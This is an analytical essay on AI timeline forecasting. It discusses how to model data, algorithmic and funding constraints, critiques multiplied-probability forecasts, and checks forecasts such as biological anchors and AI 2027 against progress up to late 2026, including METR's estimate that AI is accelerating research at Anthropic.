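Running the finished model backwards is a partial check on either method. When titotal did this with the 2025 model, its results matched neither the measured time horizons nor plausible estimates of how much AI had sped up research, mostly because of the coding bug. Lifland and his colleagues now consider such tests useful but give them little weight, because METR's trend has few data points and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

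The trend can also contain a temporary boost. Kokotajlo noticed that time horizons had grown faster since 2024, and he thought the most likely reason was that companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning from a low starting point. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute, companies can't keep increasing its share, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. A forecaster who extends only the recent trend would miss this slowdown. Modelling the limit explicitly corrects the forecast without counting the limit twice, because it was not yet binding when METR measured the trend.

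#### Double counting in the spread

The same mistake can occur with background uncertainty. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One way to turn the rule into probabilities is

chance of a break within t years = t / (T + t)

where T is the age of the trend. METR's trend was about six years old in 2025, so this formula gave a 25% chance of a break within two years and a 50% chance within six. These figures cover every possible cause, including causes that nobody has thought of.

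Suppose the forecaster adds an explicit funding crash with a 10% chance in the same two years. The 25% already included the chance of a crash, so the forecaster should leave about 15% for everything else. Keeping the full 25% and adding the crash would count the funding risk twice. Forecasters rarely say what their background uncertainty covers, so this mistake is hard to spot.

### Missing accelerators and broken limits

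Progress can also run faster than the trend, and a forecaster who lists only constraints will miss this. Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mostly because his model left out AI's help with designing and making hardware, the automation of the wider economy, and the option of switching to research that needs less compute. These effects matter less for when the Automated Coder itself arrives, because new hardware takes a long time to design and build.

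Kokotajlo doubts many of the supposed constraints. He describes the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He finds two remaining limitations plausible: AI systems do not keep learning from experience as people do, and they need too many examples. But he isn't sure that AI has to overcome either before it can greatly speed up AI research. Companies could train larger versions of current systems on many more kinds of tasks, and faster research might then remove the limitations.

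This history is a good argument against hard caps, because a forecast that capped training text would have predicted a halt that never came. It is a weaker argument against terms that only slow progress, because researchers needed time and money to get past each limit, and the next one may take more of both. It also has little bearing on funding, because the limits Kokotajlo has in mind are technical. A new training method may make lenders more willing to finance a data centre, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

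### Multiplying a list of conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a different kind of explicit model in their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Condition | Probability |
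|---|---|
| Researchers develop the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail development | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
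| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so the overall probability is 0.4%. Most of the individual estimates look moderate, and several look generous.

The list includes an economic constraint, the risk of depression, but removing it entirely would raise the forecast only from 0.40% to 0.42%. Increasing the probability of low running costs from 16% to 80% would raise the forecast to 2%. Kokotajlo had objected to Sanders's high estimate of those costs.

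#### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned against this style of forecasting in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* because a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. His example was the election analyst Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail.

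*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), by Jeff Kaufman, whose own forecasts Yudkowsky had criticised, quotes the main error that Yudkowsky identified, which is failing to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that every earlier stage has succeeded. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages using his original view of Trump, although a Trump who had got that far would have shown himself to be a much stronger candidate. Similarly, if AI researchers have found the algorithms and brought the running costs down, they were probably better at solving problems than the forecaster expected, so the remaining conditions are also more likely to be met.

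Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this danger. Because they assumed that the earlier conditions held, they gave the expansion of chip production a much higher probability than they otherwise would have, and they raised their estimates of the risks of regulation and war for the same reason. Critics doubted that these adjustments were enough.

#### How ten likely conditions combine

If a milestone requires ten independent conditions, each with an 80% probability, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

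Now suppose that the conditions are correlated. There is a 75% chance that AI is easier than it looks, in which case each condition holds with 95% probability, and a 25% chance that it is harder, in which case each holds with only 35% probability. Each condition still has an 80% probability on its own, but the chance that all ten hold is now 45%. Each condition that holds makes it more likely that AI is easy, so the probability of the next one rises, from 80% for the first to 88% for the second and 92% for the third. A forecaster who kept using 80% for each later condition would be treating the conditions as independent without meaning to.

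Alternative routes also raise the probability of reaching the milestone. If developers can work around half of the failed conditions, each condition stops the milestone only 10% of the time. The probability is then 35% even if the conditions are independent, and 59% if they are correlated as above.

| How the conditions combine | Probability of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Independent, all necessary | 11% |
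| Independent, with a way around half of the failures | 35% |
| Correlated, all necessary | 45% |
| Correlated, with a way around half of the failures | 59% |
| Independent, each failure costs two years and there are five years to spare | 68% |

The last row reflects an objection to the essay from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He pointed out that a war or an expensive algorithm makes AI harder to build without making it impossible, so forecasters should add up such setbacks. If each failure delays the project by two years and it has five years to spare, it misses its deadline only when three or more conditions fail. He compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. That method gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

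Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI past 2043, and that they expected most wars not to cause such a delay. They also thought that success by 2043 would probably come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would matter. Their numbers are therefore coherent, but the risk from war depends on how early the technology would otherwise arrive, which a single percentage doesn't show. In a model that simulates dates, a more optimistic assumption about algorithms would automatically lower the estimated risk from war.

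The essay's list also included five events that could derail AI but none that could speed it up. A commenter proposed three: a race between countries, an expensive superhuman AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that drives up investment. If each has a 5% chance of happening and any one is enough, the overall forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Assuming that one is enough is generous, since a project that is decades behind would need more than a boom. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include such events and that doing so gave much higher numbers. Christiano expected disruptions to slow technology on balance, but noted that they also raise very small probabilities by adding uncertainty.

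Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct chance that all ten conditions hold, provided that each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met. It becomes misleading when a forecaster treats a source of delay as a pass-or-fail test. Most of the timeline models discussed so far avoid this because their constraints change a growth rate, from which the simulation calculates the date. Forecasters who add a constraint should also model it as a change in growth rate, unless failure would stop development permanently.

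### A rule for deciding

These arguments suggest giving a constraint its own term when it could bind before the milestone, has measurable indicators, and would change the forecast. Modeling a constraint that binds only after the milestone adds parameters without improving the predicted date. If a constraint has no indicators, the forecaster cannot tell when its term is wrong.

How much a constraint changes a forecast depends partly on how wide the forecast already is, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding a constraint with a standard deviation of one year to a forecast with a standard deviation of four years raises the total to only 4.1 years. If the forecast's standard deviation is 1.5 years, the same constraint raises it to 1.8, an increase of a fifth. The constraint may also move the average date, so the forecaster should run the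 model both without it and with a severe but plausible version of it.

Some constraints could limit progress early and matter a great deal but have no good indicators. A dated scenario suits these constraints, as does a judgemental adjustment whose size is recorded separately. If Lifland had recorded separate adjustments for data and for unknown model errors, he could later have revised the data adjustment without reconsidering the other.

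#### Data

A cap on training text fails the test because the amount of text has been a poor guide to when progress will slow. The rate at which better data raises efficiency does better on the test, because it affects progress now and halving it delayed the milestone by 0.9 years in the earlier example. But its indicators are weak, since AI companies publish little about what they spend on data or what they get for it. It is therefore reasonable to model this rate as a separate trend with a wide range for the Automated Coder, as long as the modeller removes the gains due to better data from the existing efficiency trend.

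Records of how good researchers choose their experiments could be scarcer, and a shortage of them would matter more for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Nobody publishes a measure of how many such records exist or how much AI systems learn from them. A dated scenario is better here, such as a 25% chance that the shortage delays that milestone by two years.

#### Algorithmic limits

Almost any timeline model should include an equation for diminishing returns to research, because they already slow progress. Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely, but the model should represent that uncertainty as a range of values for the growth parameter.

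A final ceiling on efficiency usually fails the test in forecasts of the Automated Coder but may pass it in forecasts of superintelligence. Efficiency gains that depend on the size of training runs pass the test only if the forecaster expects training compute and experiment compute to grow at different rates.

#### Funding

Funding has the best indicators of the three constraints. Listed companies report their capital spending every quarter, and bond sales, chip orders and construction projects give some indication of how much compute will be available a year or two later. Whether a funding limit could delay a milestone depends on when the milestone is expected. For a milestone expected in 2027, data centres already under construction will supply most of the compute, so a small allowance for funding limits in the forecast's late tail is enough. For one expected in 2030 or later, a gradual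 slowdown in spending could add years, so the forecaster should explicitly tie compute growth to investment.

A sudden crash is harder to model because its yearly probability is a guess. It is still worth including as a scenario with a specific date, since the delay it would cause is fairly easy to calculate and readers can substitute their own probability.

Indicators are most useful when the forecaster decides in advance how to respond to them. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would treat fourfold or greater growth in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and a doubling or less as evidence for longer ones.

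## How have these choices fared against events?

Readers can check a timeline model against events up to late 2026 by comparing the growth it assumed in compute and efficiency with actual growth, or the abilities it predicted for a given date with those AI had by then. Forecasters have published several of these comparisons, but hardly any tests that remove a single term from a model, such as slower growth in compute, to see whether the forecast becomes more or less accurate.

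### Biological anchors, input by input

According to Astral Codex Ten, the central date in Cotra's biological anchors forecast was about twenty years too late, and most of the error came from its estimate of algorithmic-efficiency growth. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, many of which resemble Cotra's, against Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Cotra and Davidson were both close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computation would get cheaper. But they had algorithmic efficiency growing by about 1.3x a year, while Epoch's figure was 3x.

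They therefore expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by 12 orders of magnitude at each rate, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the central requirement in biological anchors.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6x | 21.6 |
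| Compute corrected | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| Efficiency corrected | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11.7 |

These constant rates leave out ceilings and any help from AI in research. Correcting efficiency alone shortens the forecast by more than eight years, while correcting compute alone shortens it by less than four. When Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch's numbers, the result was 2030.

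Crox could trace the error to efficiency because it was a separate input. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

But the model can't show whether the missing growth came from algorithms or data, because it has one term for both. If two-thirds of the efficiency gain came from better data, as the experiment with small models suggested, algorithms alone improved by about 1.4x a year, close to Cotra's 1.3x. Her main source measured progress on a fixed set of images, so it could not have captured gains from better training data. Astral Codex Ten has a different explanation, that progress looks slower on easy tasks such as matching an early image classifier. Both explanations could be right, but checking them would have required a separate data term.

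Cotra also entered efficiency growth as a single value for each hypothesis, and an explicit term with no range can be worse than a wide spread. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said at the time that the fixed values made the forecast overconfident. With a range from 1.3x to 3x, the 12 orders of magnitude would have taken 13 to 22 years, and today's dates, which the report gave less than a 10% chance, would have been well inside the forecast.

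Six years of data have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her limits. Spending is still far below her cap of 1% of national output, and nobody has seen algorithmic efficiency level off near a ceiling.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about abilities as well as inputs. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Their preferred ways of averaging gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction was 84%.

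The individual results were uneven. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's original published curve, which contained an error.

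By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Comparing the two estimates doesn't cleanly measure acceleration, because the forecasters had dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. They were also grading their own predictions. *AI 2027* described what they considered the most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast, so they expected some of the shortfall.

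The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in compute and human labour, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These constraints therefore make the forecast dates six months to a year later, and it is too early to know whether adding them was right.

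The 2025 shortfall isn't evidence for modelling these limits explicitly either. Compute growth was mostly on pace that year, except perhaps in the largest training run, so slower compute growth can't explain much of the shortfall.

### Most forecasters were too slow

People who forecast by judgement, by contrast, mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly, since most of what they expected within six months happened within six to eighteen.

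| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
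| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his early errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

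These forecasters seldom said how much they were allowing for data, algorithms or money, so we can't tell from the comparison which allowance was too large. The misses also aren't independent, because the faster trend after 2024 probably caused most of them. Several concern mathematics and programming, where a data shortage would show up last. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

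How well these choices seem to have fared also depends on when they are judged. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had fallen short of a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which the 50% time horizon would already have reached eight hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but not dramatically so. Five months later, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, although the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

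### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo brought their dates forward in April for reasons unrelated to the three constraints. The AI Futures Project had new time-horizon measurements, and both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. If every doubling were equally hard, ten doublings would take 40 months at Kokotajlo's new rate instead of 55. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

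The August update changed the dates only slightly. The larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

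From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same answer. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A rival model that had given it a 40% chance should now get ten times as much weight relative to theirs as before. But the estimate for all developers would imply a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less surprising.

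They responded by running the model many times, with its equations and parameter distributions unchanged, and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
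| Trend in research speed-up for each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simple trends give later dates than the full model, even though they have no terms for compute, data or money. Over a few months, the full model's feedback from automated research outweighs its constraints, and the filter selects runs in which that feedback is already strong. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates got later, because the surviving runs had risen to 1.7 more gradually. The timing is uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

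Lifland and his colleagues looked for their mistake in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The surprise was mainly how much AI helps with research before it can do all of it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had given lower expectations of that help as a significant reason its dates were years later than the old model's. The new evidence goes against those lower expectations, but it doesn't support the old model's accidental assumption that research never gets harder.

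### Did METR's evidence rule out a bottleneck?

The report bears most directly on the experiment compute constraint. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much help researchers must be getting from AI if the pace of progress has doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She widened this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

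Cotra then assumed that research output depends equally on labour and experiment compute:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute on trend, labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at a faster rate than before, so she raised the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls.

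Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest claims some economists have made about experiment compute as a bottleneck, because a bottleneck that severe would have prevented any amount of labour from doubling the pace of progress. The evidence doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always found more plausible, or show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing. He updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

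According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how far ahead METR was looking.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes Cotra's assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. That would leave a speedup of about 1.5-fold to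 explain, instead of 1.9-fold.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to avoid going back from the newest AI to GPT-5.2. This implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. The true figure for Anthropic is probably well above 1.3 and could easily be below 7.

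Cotra and Tadepalli accept roughly the same acceleration but disagree about one input. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how fast its experiment compute grew.

#### Was it automation at all?

The faster trend may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that continued after METR's report, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's trend sped up in late 2025, so the company may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the boost is the temporary kind that Kokotajlo expected to fade, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration.

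dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration would still make the 1.7-fold estimate too high.

The index may also overstate how useful AI is in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from the index with the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and an AI must handle them before it can replace human researchers. If developers lack training data for that kind of work, a forecast based on benchmarks would not reflect the shortage.

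Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are a reasonable possibility but not the most likely outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What events have not tested

None of the dates forecast for a compute slowdown has arrived yet. Whitfill and colleagues expected compute to keep growing at about its old rate until around 2028, so the fast progress of 2026 is no evidence against the four-year delay they forecast. AI funding has not crashed either, and the central estimate is that training runs will exhaust public text in about two years.

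Events have mostly not tested whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because companies have kept increasing both training and experiment compute. Under those conditions, a model with that dependence predicts much the same progress as one in which algorithms improve on their own.

METR's findings also cover only AI research. Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would have to learn many jobs for which developers have less data, and Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines have usually expected the delay to come at that stage.

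If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a slowdown in 2028 will come too late to affect it, and nobody will learn whether the model's term for the slowdown was accurate. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, the constraints won't necessarily be the reason, because nostalgebraist's explanation and Naam's would account for a late date equally well.

### A fairer test

A better way to judge a constraint is to build a model with and without it, fit both versions to data up to a cut-off date, and score their forecasts against what happened next. A third version should omit the constraint but predict a wider range of outcomes, since many forecasters do this instead of modelling the constraint. The modeller has to refit every other parameter in each version. Otherwise, a version without diminishing returns, for example, would keep a growth rate that was chosen to go with them.

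The versions should predict things that someone measures several times a year, such as time horizons, training compute and spending, because a single milestone gives only one result. A standard way to score them is to add up

ln p(outcome)

over all the outcomes, where p is the probability density the version gave to what happened. A forecast that is narrow and right scores best, one that is narrow and wrong scores worst, and a wide one falls in between. An extra parameter earns nothing unless it improves predictions of data the modeller hasn't used.

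The inputs given to the versions also affect what is tested. Supplying the actual growth in compute tests the equations that turn compute into ability, and having the versions predict compute as well also tests the funding term. Running the test both ways would show which part of a forecast went wrong, as Crox's comparison did for biological anchors.

Measurement error limits how quickly such a test can distinguish between versions. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.28 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.9. If two versions predict horizons that differ by a factor of two, it would take about five independent measurements of that precision to favour one version by 20 to 1. In practice it would take more, because the versions' predictions are uncertain and METR tests different AIs on many of the same tasks, so its measurements aren't fully independent.

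Suppose a compute slowdown begins in January 2028 and halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon would otherwise double every seven months, forecasts with and without the slowdown would differ by a factor of two after 14 months, in early 2029. By then today's tasks will probably be too easy. Kinniment and colleagues are already finding AI's research abilities harder to measure, so evaluators would need new tests that overlap with the old ones.

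A deliberate slowdown would spoil the comparison, because many forecasts assume there won't be one. Such a slowdown is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow its pace. Forecasters would need to say in advance what counts as a deliberate slowdown and how they would separate its effects from those of a shortage of money or chips.

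Modellers could run an earlier test on past data, forecasting from only what researchers had published by the end of 2021, then 2022, 2023 and 2024. But they would still be choosing their equations knowing how fast AI improved afterwards. They should therefore also publish the competing versions now, with the settings frozen, and score them as new results come in.
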